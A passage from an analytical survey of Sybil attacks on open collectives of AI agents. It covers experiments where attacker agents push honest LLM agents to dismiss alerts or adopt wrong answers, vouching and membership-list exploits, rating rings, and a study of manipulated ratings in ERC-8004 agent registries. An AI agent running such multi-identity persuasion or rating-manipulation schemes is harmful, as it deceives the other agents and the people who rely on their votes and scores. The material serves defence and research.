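Magistrali and Shani had predicted these results using only a count of dismissals. If honest agents dismiss with probability m, and k of the N agents always dismiss, the chance that an agent sees a dismissal is approximately

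φ = ((N − k)m + k)/N

They combined this with pre-attack measurements of how agents responded to each number of remembered dismissals. The predictions were within one percentage point of the results. This is some evidence that the number of voices matters regardless of what they say, though a constant guess of 65% would also have met the study's standard for success.

A second experiment showed that arguments also matter. With three attackers that gave reasons and a slightly different alert, dismissals rose by 21 percentage points when honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons, and fell by 2 points when they could. Attackers that kept the expert title but gave no reasons had a smaller effect. But sharing reasons is not a dependable defence. In a later test with six attackers, it made the agents less responsive to the attack but more inclined to dismiss alerts to begin with, and most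 of the group settled on dismissal sooner.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers, without any arguments. All seven peers chose the same wrong option. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when asked to reason first. That is far below the 44.8% that Huang and colleagues' single arguing attacker achieved, though the figures are not directly comparable because the models and questions differed and that attacker had 16 rounds. Still, a large majority that gives no arguments seems to have less influence than one persistent speaker.

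An operator can make even silent identities somewhat more effective by choosing their labels. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that a majority giving the wrong answer belonged to its own group, the model conformed in 16.7% of trials, compared with 7.6% when the majority belonged to another group. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" produced a difference.

Adding more peers also has diminishing returns when each one presents an argument. Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026), in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, gave six small models human-written debate arguments and measured how far their support for a motion moved. Four peers had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two. Gu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the share of adversaries in a group, rather than their number, predicted whether agents changed sides. This is hard to reconcile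 with the comparison between pairs and groups of ten, where the attacker's share hardly mattered on average. Differences between models may explain part of the conflict.

Together, these experiments suggest that in a discussion, what the attackers say and how persistently they say it matter more than how many of them there are. Because only the number of attackers counts in a vote, limiting each operator to one identity should protect a vote much better than it protects the discussion before it.

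### From laboratory groups to open collectives

These groups were small. A typical debate has about three to ten agents, according to Okawa (2026) in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, while an open collective can have thousands. The effect of size is hard to predict. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can amplify or reverse individual models' preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

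Okawa offers one explanation, using a model from physics. Let m(t) be the group's average opinion in round t, from −1 to +1. Let J be the strength of conformity, h a small initial leaning, and β a number that is larger when the agents' choices are less random. Then

m(t + 1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)]

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. When βJ is greater than 1, even a very small leaning h can pull the whole group to one side. Okawa studied the models' existing biases and included no attackers, but a few Sybil identities could plausibly supply the initial leaning. The model predicts a gradual change in small groups and a sharper one in large groups, so a large collective might tip more suddenly than a group of ten. But Magistrali and Shani's forecasts remained fairly accurate for groups of 24 and 48, though they tended to overestimate the attackers' effect.

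Some features of the laboratory groups probably favoured the attackers. Huang and colleagues' agents all shared one model and could only talk, whereas an agent with web access could look up a painter's birthplace. Looking things up helps less with questions of judgement, such as whether a new tool is safe. The honest agents also had no reason to be suspicious, whereas a sensible owner would tell an agent in an open collective to be wary of strangers. The scheduling experiment is closer to an open collective, because each agent worked for a different person and had a private calendar, but it had at most eight agents.

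Other features of the experiment restricted the attackers. Huang and colleagues used groups of ten agents, at most three of them attackers, whereas an operator in an open collective can keep adding identities. Each agent also spoke exactly once per round, which limited how often an attacker could repeat its claim.

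## What a membership list can and cannot prove

An operator's k identities can outvote or divide 20 honest agents only after the collective has added those identities to its membership list. Research on agreement among unreliable computers usually takes that list as given. Alchieri, Bessani and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Connectivity Requirements for Solving Byzantine Consensus with Unknown Participants* that in a standard network the set of participants is fixed and known. Johansen (2015) warns that errors in how a system maintains its membership information can cripple any fault tolerance built on it.

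### A roster with an accountable gatekeeper

A membership list is all the protection many groups of agents need. Suppose the 20 honest operators are companies that form a consortium. Each company signs a contract and submits one agent's public key. A secretary looks up the company's registration, asks who owns it, and adds one line to the list. Each line then represents one company, so the f in n ≥ 3f + 1 is again a number of companies. With n = 20, an attacker would need to control seven companies to break agreement.

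This arrangement is simple, since a member can check a message by looking up one key. To revoke a membership, the secretary strikes out a line, and everyone who downloads the new version stops counting that member. An expelled company can't return with a fresh key, because the secretary checks companies and will recognise the name. If a member loses its key, it can call the secretary and have a new one entered on the same line. Nobody has to trust a chip maker or buy particular hardware, and a flaw in one product line can't invalidate many memberships at once.

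A complete list also has a technical advantage. Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues (2009) note in *Brahms* that when every member holds the full list, faulty members cannot push correct ones off it. Douceur didn't object to lists of this kind. His example of a system with an explicit certifying authority was Farsite, a distributed file system he had worked on.

The weak point is the secretary, who might take a bribe, miss a common owner behind two companies, or turn away a competitor. Manual checks are also too slow for a collective that receives hundreds of applications a day. Under open admission there is no secretary, so the members would have to check applicants themselves.

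### Douceur's model of an open system

In Douceur's model, every entity is connected to a shared communication cloud, and any message it sends reaches all the others within a limited time. Correct entities present one identity each. Faulty entities are Byzantine, limited only by their resources, and may present more than one. All entities can use public-key cryptography, which none of them can break.

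Honest members have better conditions in the model than in a real network, because messages never get lost and no attacker can flood a victim off the network. This makes the negative results stronger, since an attack that works under these conditions should also work under worse ones. Douceur deliberately left out direct cables between participants. A cable shows that there is a separate machine at the other end, so whoever laid it has acted as an identifying authority.

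"The Sybil Attack" models entities as pieces of infrastructure with limited computing power, storage and bandwidth. Applying its results to an operator requires adding up all such resources the operator owns or can rent.

Without an authority, a member can judge a stranger by testing it directly or by relying on members it has already accepted. Douceur proved two lemmas (supporting results) about each method.

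### Testing newcomers directly

Two identities can convince a stranger that they are separate only by performing a task that one entity could not perform alone. Douceur described three such tests. A member can ask for identities and accept only the replies that arrive within a short interval, which uses up bandwidth. It can give each identity a large block of random data to store and later ask for excerpts. It can also set a computational puzzle, in which the member picks a large random number y and the newcomer has to find strings x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in a given number of binary zeros. The newcomer can find them only by trial and error, and each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the member can check the answer with a single hash.

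The first lemma is that if an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant who can pass the test, it can present ρ identities (rounded down). The proof is that if some amount of computing power is enough for one identity, ten times that amount is enough for ten. If the collective makes its puzzle easy enough for a member running on one small server, an operator with 21 such servers can outvote 20 honest agents.

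Making the puzzle harder reduces ρ only by excluding the weakest honest members. A collective that stays open to a student with a laptop has to accept a large ρ.

Even this limit applies only if the member tests all identities at the same time. According to the second lemma, an attacker can pass any number of tests held one after another, because it can reuse the same resources for each. If the puzzle takes an hour, a single small server can earn 24 identities in a day and 720 in a month. An open collective is especially exposed because newcomers arrive at different times. To maintain the limit, the collective would have to retest every existing member each time someone applied.

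Storage tests partly solve this problem, because a member can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data indefinitely and drop any identity that fails to produce them. However, the test works only if the data fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything else. Douceur suggested storing valuable data, encrypted differently for each participant, so that the space would not be wasted.

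### Vouching

Members can share the work by vouching for each other, as users of the encryption program PGP do when they sign each other's keys to form a "web of trust". Suppose a member accepts any newcomer vouched for by q identities it has already accepted. Douceur's third lemma states that a group F of faulty entities can then bring in an unlimited number of identities if it has at least q entities, or if its combined resources at least equal those of q + |F| of the weakest participants.

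The first case is easy to see. If q is 4, four dishonest members can vouch for a thousand invented ones. In the second case, the group has fewer than q entities but passes the direct test several times. If entity k has resources r_k and the weakest participant has r_M, the group gets

⌊r₁/r_M⌋ + ⌊r₂/r_M⌋ + … identities,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Rounding loses less than one identity per entity, so a total of q + |F| always leaves at least q. A single operator with five small servers is therefore sure to have four vouchers. Every identity after that is free, because the vouchers can sign for it without any test.

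The fourth lemma is more surprising, because the attacker needs no more than the minimum resources and every checker is honest. Let C be the set of correct entities. If they do not coordinate the times of their tests, one minimal attacker can present

g = ⌊|C|/q⌋

identities. With 20 honest checkers and four required vouchers, g is 5. The attacker might show its first identity to agents 1 to 4 on Monday, its second to agents 5 to 8 on Tuesday, and so on until Friday, using the same server every day. Each identity passes a genuine test and gets four truthful vouchers. A member who then accepts anyone with four vouchers will accept all five.

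Douceur concluded that if each faulty entity can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities. When g is 5, a tolerance of one third falls to one fifteenth. This is slightly pessimistic, because the extra identities also enlarge the total. The limit is one in eleven when they are counted, since two attackers alongside the 20 honest operators would hold ten of the 30 identities, just enough to break agreement.

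The calculation is too optimistic in another respect. The attacker has five accepted identities and the rule requires four vouchers, so by the third lemma those five can admit as many more as the attacker likes. This happens whenever g is at least q. The collective could prevent it by letting only the original 20 vouch, but newcomers would then never become full members. Alternatively, it could require five vouchers, which would leave the attacker with four identities, one too few to admit others, but a second attacker using the same method would make up the shortfall.

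With 11 required vouchers, g falls to 1. But then every honest newcomer has to satisfy 11 checkers, and ten members who don't respond could block all admissions.

Coordinated testing would also prevent the attack described in the fourth lemma, but a newcomer would face 20 tests at once. Douceur found that when the tests are puzzles, the newcomer can join all 20 random numbers into one string and search for a single solution that answers every puzzle. An attacker might use the same method to answer puzzles set for several of its own identities, but a checker can detect this by comparing the solutions, which would contain the same combined string. Storage tests probably allow no such shortcut, because every bit kept for one checker is unavailable for another.

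### What the result depends on

According to Douceur, resource tests can work in theory if three conditions hold together: all entities have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of required vouchers exceeds the number of faulty entities in the whole system. He argued that no large system could meet them. The first looks particularly hopeless for AI agents, since one member may run on a home computer and another may belong to a company with a data centre. The third gets harder to meet as a system grows, because the number of faulty members tends to grow too.

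The proofs also depend on members knowing little about strangers. In Douceur's model, entities have no location. In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod drop this assumption and use message delays as evidence of distance. A machine can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer than it is, as long as each query contains a random string that the reply must repeat.

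Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are 3,000 km apart, and the only attacker is less than 1,500 km from A. The attacker can invent any number of identities near A, but none of them can answer B fast enough to pass as a machine within 1,500 km of B. A member who stores copies of a file with n identities near A and n near B can therefore be sure that n separate machines have it, even if all the identities near A are fake. Bazzi and Konjevod call this a group-distinctness test. It gives a minimum number of distinct entities in a group without identifying them, which is often enough for redundancy.

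The method works less well when attackers cooperate. On a flat surface, three honest measuring stations can expose a single machine that claims a false position inside the triangle they form. But three colluding machines, one next to each station, can imitate a single machine anywhere in that triangle. Bazzi and Konjevod offer protocols that limit the damage from collusion under certain conditions, such as when applicants can only broadcast their replies.

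In a collective of agents, though, votes should depend on operators, and location is evidence about machines. An operator can rent servers on several continents in an afternoon. Honest agents in the same data centre would look like one machine, so a location test could badly undercount them.

Other systems appear to have no authority but rely on one indirectly. CFS, a cooperative storage system, identified each participant partly by a hash of its internet address, so it depended on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that changes to address allocation made for unrelated reasons, such as the privacy extensions then proposed for the newer IPv6 address format, could undermine such a system's security. He noted that keys built into device hardware also rely on a trusted agency.

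### Lists that nobody holds in full

In a network with thousands of participants who come and go, keeping a complete list on every machine requires a lot of communication. Many systems use gossip protocols instead. Each participant, or node, keeps a small list of other nodes, called its view, and continually updates it by exchanging messages with them. Ideally, the view resembles a random sample of the whole membership.

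Small views lose the protection that a complete list offers. A node has to delete old entries to make room for newcomers, so attackers can displace honest members without getting them expelled. Attackers can flood a node with their own names or answer every request for names with a list of accomplices. Bortnikov and colleagues give an example in which half the entries in every view belong to attackers and nodes refresh their views only by asking others. Half of the requests then go to attackers, who return only attackers, and the other half go to honest nodes, whose lists are half attackers. After one round, 75% of the entries belong to attackers.

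Bitcoin's method of finding peers was vulnerable to eclipse attacks, in which an attacker takes over all of a victim's connections and can then show it a false version of the transaction record.

### How Brahms samples members

Brahms is a gossip protocol that Bortnikov and colleagues designed to withstand such attacks. Each node keeps a view of ℓ₁ entries and a separate sample list of ℓ₂ entries. Three numbers that add up to 1, written α, β and γ, determine how the node refreshes its view. With a view of 200 entries and the settings α = β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, a round goes as follows:

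1. The node sends its own name to 80 nodes that it picks at random from its view. Each such message is a push.
2. It asks another 80 randomly chosen nodes for their views. Each such request is a pull.
3. It builds a new view from 80 of the names that other nodes pushed to it, 80 of the names it pulled, and 40 names from its sample list.
4. It feeds all the names it received into the sample list.

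Each slot in the sample list has its own randomly chosen hash function, and keeps whichever name has produced the smallest hash so far. Repetition doesn't help an attacker here, since a name that arrives a thousand times gives the same hash every time. Once a slot has seen every name in the network, each name has had the same chance of filling it. (The node also pings the sampled names from time to time and resets a slot when its occupant has left.)

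Pushes are the easiest messages to abuse because they arrive unrequested. Brahms therefore requires a rate limit that makes the sender do something for each push, such as solve a puzzle or make a small payment. An attacker could still send all its allowed pushes to one victim, so a node that receives more than the expected number in a round, 80 in this example, leaves its view unchanged until the next round.

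A careful attacker can stay just below that threshold. As the victim's view fills with attackers, the victim sends more pushes to them, disappears from honest nodes' views, and eventually loses contact with them. Names from the sample list, which Bortnikov and colleagues call history samples, counter this. In their simulations with 1,000 nodes and 20% faulty pushes, a targeted newcomer with a view of 20 entries and no history samples became isolated after about ten rounds. A newcomer with a view and a sample list of 40 entries each almost always had at least one permanent honest contact within a few rounds, well before an attacker could isolate it.

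Avoiding isolation is a modest goal, however, and a node can meet it with a view that consists mostly of attackers. Let x be the attackers' share of entries in honest views, p their share of all pushes, and f their share of nodes. Bortnikov and colleagues calculate the expected share in the next round as

ψ(x) = α · p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − x)) + β(2x − x²) + γf

The first term covers pushes. Honest nodes send some of their pushes to attackers, so attackers' pushes make up more than p of those that honest nodes receive. The second term covers pulls and gives the 75% in the earlier example when x is one half and β is 1. Only the history samples, in the third term, bring in attackers at their true share f. When γ is above zero, x always settles below 100%.

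The malicious share of a node's membership list, or view, can settle well above the malicious share of the network. *RAPTEE* (Pigaglio, Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues, 2022), a study of trusted hardware in gossip networks, reports that when 18% of the nodes in Brahms were malicious, 81% of the entries in honest nodes' views were malicious. An agent that picked five partners at random from such a view would get about four attackers on average.

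The formula gives only about 40% for the same settings, but it assumes that attackers send no more than their share of pushes and that the sample lists have fully settled. At least one of these assumptions presumably failed in the larger test. Either way, attackers appear in honest views at two to four times their true share without forging a key or a signature.

### Counting names in AUPE

*AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2024), an extension of Brahms, is designed to correct the pushed and pulled names too. Each node counts how often it has received each name and keeps a small memory of candidates, 100 in the simulations. When the memory is full, a name that arrives again gets in with a probability equal to the lowest count on record divided by its own count. If the rarest name has arrived twice and another has arrived 50 times, the second has a 4% chance of getting in. The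 node then draws names for its view from this memory, so attackers gain much less by constantly advertising themselves.

The simplest version needs no special hardware. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, 26% of them malicious, 46% of the entries in honest nodes' views were malicious, compared with 77% under Brahms. Attackers still had almost twice their true share. The advantage over Brahms shrinks as the share of attackers grows, and when they made up more than 32% of nodes, they filled about 80% of the entries. Mukam and colleagues also report near-perfect results with 26% malicious nodes, but these depend on a group of trusted nodes running on protected processors.

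Mukam and colleagues found that Brahms had 71% malicious entries with 24% malicious nodes, whereas Pigaglio and colleagues had earlier found 81% with only 18%. The settings differed, and Mukam and colleagues took a third of each view from history samples instead of a fifth, which probably explains some of the gap. All the AUPE results come from simulations in which no node joined or left.

For an open collective, the more serious limitation is that these protocols assume no one holds multiple identities. Bortnikov et al. state that no node may use more than one name, and suggest a certification authority to enforce this. Pigaglio et al. and Mukam et al. also exclude Sybil attacks, but they credit Brahms's rate limit with preventing them, which seems too generous. A rate limit restricts messages, and if sending each message requires solving a puzzle, an operator with more computers can send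 more of them under more names, as in Douceur's first lemma.

Free identities would be especially damaging to AUPE. An identity appearing for the first time has a count of one, the lowest possible, so the rule always admits it. An attacker who created new identities every round would get all of them into the memory, while long-standing honest members with high counts would mostly stay out. This follows from the rule, though Mukam and colleagues had no reason to test it given their assumptions.

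Even perfect sampling would give each name an equal chance of selection, so an operator with 40 names alongside 20 honest ones would fill two thirds of each sample on average. *Foiling Sybils with HAPS in Permissionless Systems* criticises recent blockchain proposals for assuming a sampling service immune to attack. It uses the structure of network addresses to deal with Sybil identities, which means relying again on an outside authority, whoever hands out the addresses.

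### Lists that record a check and lists that replace one

The consortium's roster and a view full of attackers can look the same, since both are lists of valid keys. The difference is that the secretary checks each company before adding its key to the roster, and so has a chance to notice and refuse an operator who applies twice.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes something similar for agents. Each agent's identity must be tied to a user identity, which a legal entity can get only by passing a know-your-customer check like those banks carry out. The results go into a blockchain registry. The paper claims only to mitigate Sybil attacks by adding real-world cost and accountability, which seems fair. If the user identity behind each agent is visible, a collective can allow one vote per company, though an owner with five companies would still get five votes.

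A registry that adds any key on request records only that somebody asked for each key to be added. Signing the registry or keeping thousands of copies of it protects its entries from later changes but gives readers no evidence about the operators behind them.

The mistake often happens when one group passes a list to another. Suppose the tool-list collective lets anyone join its discussions and publishes the names of all 20 + k participants. A second collective wants experienced voters and admits everyone on the list. It assumes the first group checked that the participants were distinct, but the first group never needed to know. If each entry recorded who examined the applicant, what they examined and when, the second group could see that nobody had done this check.

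## Agent registries and reputation scores built on free identities

A system that admits agents without checking them can still try to sort them later by their behaviour. A reputation score summarises an agent's past dealings as a number. Anyone can easily create new keys, but a good record should take time to build, so a thousand new identities should have very little influence.

Loiseau's university lectures, *Network Economics* (2016), show how much a shared record can help. Two agents deal with each other repeatedly, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, it gets 2 points and its partner loses 1. If the partner then stops cooperating, the cheater gains one extra point now but loses a point in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth δ points today, cooperating is at least as good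 as cheating when δ is at least 0.5.

If 20 agents meet in random pairs and remember only their own dealings, Loiseau's threshold rises to about 0.97, because a cheat seldom meets the same victim again. If everyone can look up everyone else's record, the threshold falls back to 0.5.

In this model, newcomers start with a good reputation, so a cheat can come back under a new name. Loiseau notes that an entry fee can prevent this, but honest newcomers have to pay it too. A collective could instead start newcomers at zero and make them earn ratings, but an operator with free identities can use them to write those ratings itself.

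### How a rating ring works

Suppose agent D has had two customers, who both rated it 40 out of 100. D's operator creates identities A, B and C and uses each to rate D 100. D's average rises from 40 to 76, and its median rises to 100. Giving more weight to well-rated reviewers doesn't help much if A, B and C can first give each other high ratings.

Many sites forbid participants to rate themselves. The software enforces this by comparing the reviewer's account with the account that owns the agent being reviewed. An operator who owns the agent through one account and reviews it from another passes this check, so the ban works only if a second account is hard to get.

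Separate operators can also form a ring by trading good ratings, and requiring proof that they are distinct would not stop them. But they have to find willing partners, any of whom might report the scheme, whereas an operator with Sybil identities needs no partners.

### Why a score that treats all names alike can't resist copies

Ratings form a network in which each identity is a node and a link from i to j carries a number for how much i trusts j. A reputation function turns the network into a score for each node. The function is symmetric if renaming the nodes moves the scores to the new names and changes nothing else. A plain average of the ratings a node receives is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages.

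Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function can stop an operator from using extra identities to catch up with somebody who ranked above it. (The trivial exception is a function that gives everyone the same score.)

The proof works by copying the whole network. Let v be the operator's identity and w an honest member with a higher score. The operator creates a new identity for every node, including a copy w′ of w, and links the copies to each other exactly as the originals are linked. The operator needs no honest member's help, because it controls both ends of every new link. The network is now two identical halves with no links between them. Swapping every node with its copy leaves the network unchanged, so a symmetric function has to give w′ the same score as w. The operator, which ranked below w before, now has an identity that ranks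 level with it.

Even a tie does harm, because a stranger who sees two equal scores has no reason to prefer w. Copying a collective of 20 agents takes 20 new keys. Loiseau also reports a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric function fails on some network even if the operator may add only one identity.

### Scores that start from a trusted member

The swap no longer works if the calculation treats one node differently from the rest. For example, it can measure all scores from a root, a member that the people using the scores have chosen to trust. The operator can copy the root's links, but the scores are still measured from the original root.

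One such method treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores D by the maximum flow from the root to D. The operator can build any network it likes behind D, but all flow into that network must pass through links that honest members have made to the operator, so extra identities can't raise D's score. Post, Shah and Mislove used this method in Bazaar, a reputation system for online marketplaces, and based the network on past successful transactions.

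According to Loiseau, maximum flow protects scores but not ranks. An operator can't raise its own score, but it can lower a competitor's score by withdrawing links that carry trust to the competitor. PathRank, which scores nodes by their shortest path from the root, protects both. A competitor who ranks above the operator is closer to the root, so the competitor's shortest path can't run through the operator.

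EigenTrust, an older method designed for file-sharing networks, starts from a group of pre-trusted members. It computes

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where t is the list of everyone's scores, C holds each member's ratings of the others, scaled to add up to 1, p divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted members, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The formula describes a random walk. At each step, the walker jumps back to a pre-trusted member with probability a, and otherwise follows one of the current member's ratings to somebody else. A member's score is the share of time that the walker spends there. If no outsider has rated anyone in a ring, the walker never reaches it, and all its members score zero however many there are.

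The ring becomes useful once an honest member rates D. Suppose a is 0.2 and honest members' ratings direct 1% of all trust to D. If D passes its trust back to honest members, its score is roughly 0.8%. If D and a second identity give all their trust to each other, the walker circles between them until its next jump, and D's score rises to about 2.2%. The operator's two identities together hold about 4%, and replacing the second identity with a thousand others changes neither D's score nor the operator's total.

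EigenTrust avoids the theorem by being asymmetric. The number of identities an agent creates hardly matters, but an agent still benefits from creating one extra. Every member also sees the same scores, because all members share one pre-trusted group. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* considers a reputation system Sybil-proof only if it allows full personalisation, where each member can compute scores from its own point of view. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) argues that networks where agents do work for each other need stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's.

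Roots also have drawbacks, because somebody has to choose them and a newcomer scores zero until a member with some trust rates it. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks, working without trusted parties and applying to many kinds of network. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* points out that EigenTrust and similar systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with an operator who replaces an agent's code. The new program would inherit the old one's score.

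### ERC-8004 and its three registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone can write to such a ledger from a wallet, which is essentially a key pair with an address, by paying a small fee called gas. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It defines three registries:

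- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each with a value and up to two free-text tags for what the value measures. Any address may rate an agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store verdicts on an agent's work by independent validators. A validator could repeat the work, check a cryptographic proof or rely on an attestation from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor.

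An agent's number is a token that its owner can sell. Ratings are attached to the number, so a buyer presumably gets the seller's reputation with it.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and reputation record on the three chains up to 13 May 2026. Two earlier studies covered only Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
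| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
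| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

### Registrations and working agents

Few of the 173,473 registered agents seem to offer a service. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents have a valid file, but hardly any of the files list a service. The study's summary describes the listed services as live, but Xiong and colleagues checked only that a file declared a service, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be even lower.

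The number of agents continues to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a proposal for limiting payments to untrusted agents, puts the total in blockchain-based markets above 550,000 by October.

Ownership figures are weak evidence of how many operators there are, because some large holders are platforms that register agents for their customers. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents, but this doesn't show that a few operators hold many identities each. On Base, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

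On BNB Smart Chain, by contrast, the top 1% of wallets own only 12.1% of the agents, so ownership appears widely spread. Yet about 49,000 agents, nearly all on that chain, have the same description, which presents them as trading agents. Either a popular template or one operator with a separate wallet for each agent could explain this.

### What it costs to change a score

The Reputation Registry does not keep an official score for each agent. It has a function that averages the ratings from whichever reviewers the caller lists. If the list includes everybody, one reviewer can set the average to anything. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, the reviewer submits the value

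v* = (n + 1)τ − nm

The registry accepts ratings up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so even a large number of honest ratings doesn't protect an agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would stop this trick. An operator could still submit k ratings of 100, where

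k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents need far fewer because they have few ratings to outweigh. Among ratings that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needed only one more to pass 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five. The table shows the gas cost of that one rating.

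Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. The ratio is large, but both amounts are tiny, and the study doesn't establish that anyone lost money because of a false rating. The payment figures are also incomplete because they exclude payments that the researchers couldn't assign to a single agent.

The specification warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks. It requires callers to name the reviewers they want to include and leaves other services to rate those reviewers. In the terms of Cheng and Friedman's theorem, an average over all reviewers is symmetric, but restricting it to reviewers the caller already trusts removes the symmetry, so the design allows a sound method. However, a new agent knows no reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to help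 it choose them do not yet exist.

### How the study flagged Sybil reviewers

A new wallet is empty, so its owner needs some of the chain's own currency to pay for gas. Xiong and colleagues found the address that first sent each reviewer this currency, then traced the first payments back to their origin. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. Reviewers whom the same address first funded on different chains also counted as linked. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers who shared an origin with others.

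A shared funding address is a sensible clue, because an operator with 50 wallets has to fund them all. It can also flag unrelated people, such as customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange, whose withdrawals may all come from one address. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges, and they give no error rate. A platform that pays its new users' first gas fees would cause the same problem, as would a company that funds several reviewing agents and discloses that it owns them.

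The method also misses some Sybil identities, because an operator can fund each wallet from a different source or through a contract. Xiong and colleagues found one operator on Base that had used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The wallets are very unlikely to belong to 80 independent customers, but the rule behind the 90.6% doesn't cover funding through a contract.

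The reviewers' rating behaviour supports some of the flags. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were scores of 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. If that group were legitimate, the flagged share of ratings there would fall from 96% to about 22%. The share of agents with no ratings from anyone else would change much less, because the group rated only 312 agents.

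The flagged ratings don't all look like praise either. For agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, Xiong and colleagues compared average scores with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by almost 16 points among agents with a valid file and a service. They lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. In the large group on BNB Smart Chain, nearly three quarters of the ratings were exactly 70, which is an odd score if the group was promoting its own members.

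On Base, flagged reviewers rated thousands of agents that had no registration file and so nothing obvious to review. Many of the tags on that chain concern risk. An automated service that scores every registered agent from several wallets would produce much the same records, and its operator might not be trying to deceive anyone. Counting those wallets as separate reviewers would still be a mistake, because they belong to one operator. Zhang and colleagues call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns, which fairly reflects the evidence.

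A separate test that doesn't rely on funding gave a similar result. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with neither a claimed proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the share of reviewers who never paid, although a customer who paid from one wallet and reviewed from another would look the same. Claimed proofs of payment didn't help to identify honest reviewers, because the registry doesn't check whether the proofs are real. On Base, flagged reviewers had written 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof and the same share of the ratings with no evidence.

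### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from searches.
2. Fix a unit and a range for each tag, so that nobody averages a revenue figure with a score out of 100.
3. Replace the average with a median or something similar, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
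4. Tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for instance by requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
6. Group reviewers by funder or by attested identity, cap each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's group.

Median scores and verified payments would make the registry easier to use but have little effect on a careful operator. A median keeps a single extreme rating from skewing the score, but the typical agent has so few ratings that a handful of wallets can still supply the majority. Requiring verified payments would stop reviewers who have never dealt with an agent, but not a ring whose members pay each other, because the operator keeps the money and loses only the fees. Deposits would cost the operator more, if somebody can judge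 disputes fairly.

Grouping by funder is useful for studying past ratings, because the reviewers had little reason to hide a shared funder. Once the grouping affects scores, operators will presumably fund their wallets separately, and honest customers of one exchange may end up sharing a single capped vote. Attested identity would be harder to evade. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test any of these fixes.

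They sent their findings to the standard's proposers before publication and say they revised the paper in response to the feedback. They don't report what the proposers said or whether they agreed to any of the changes.

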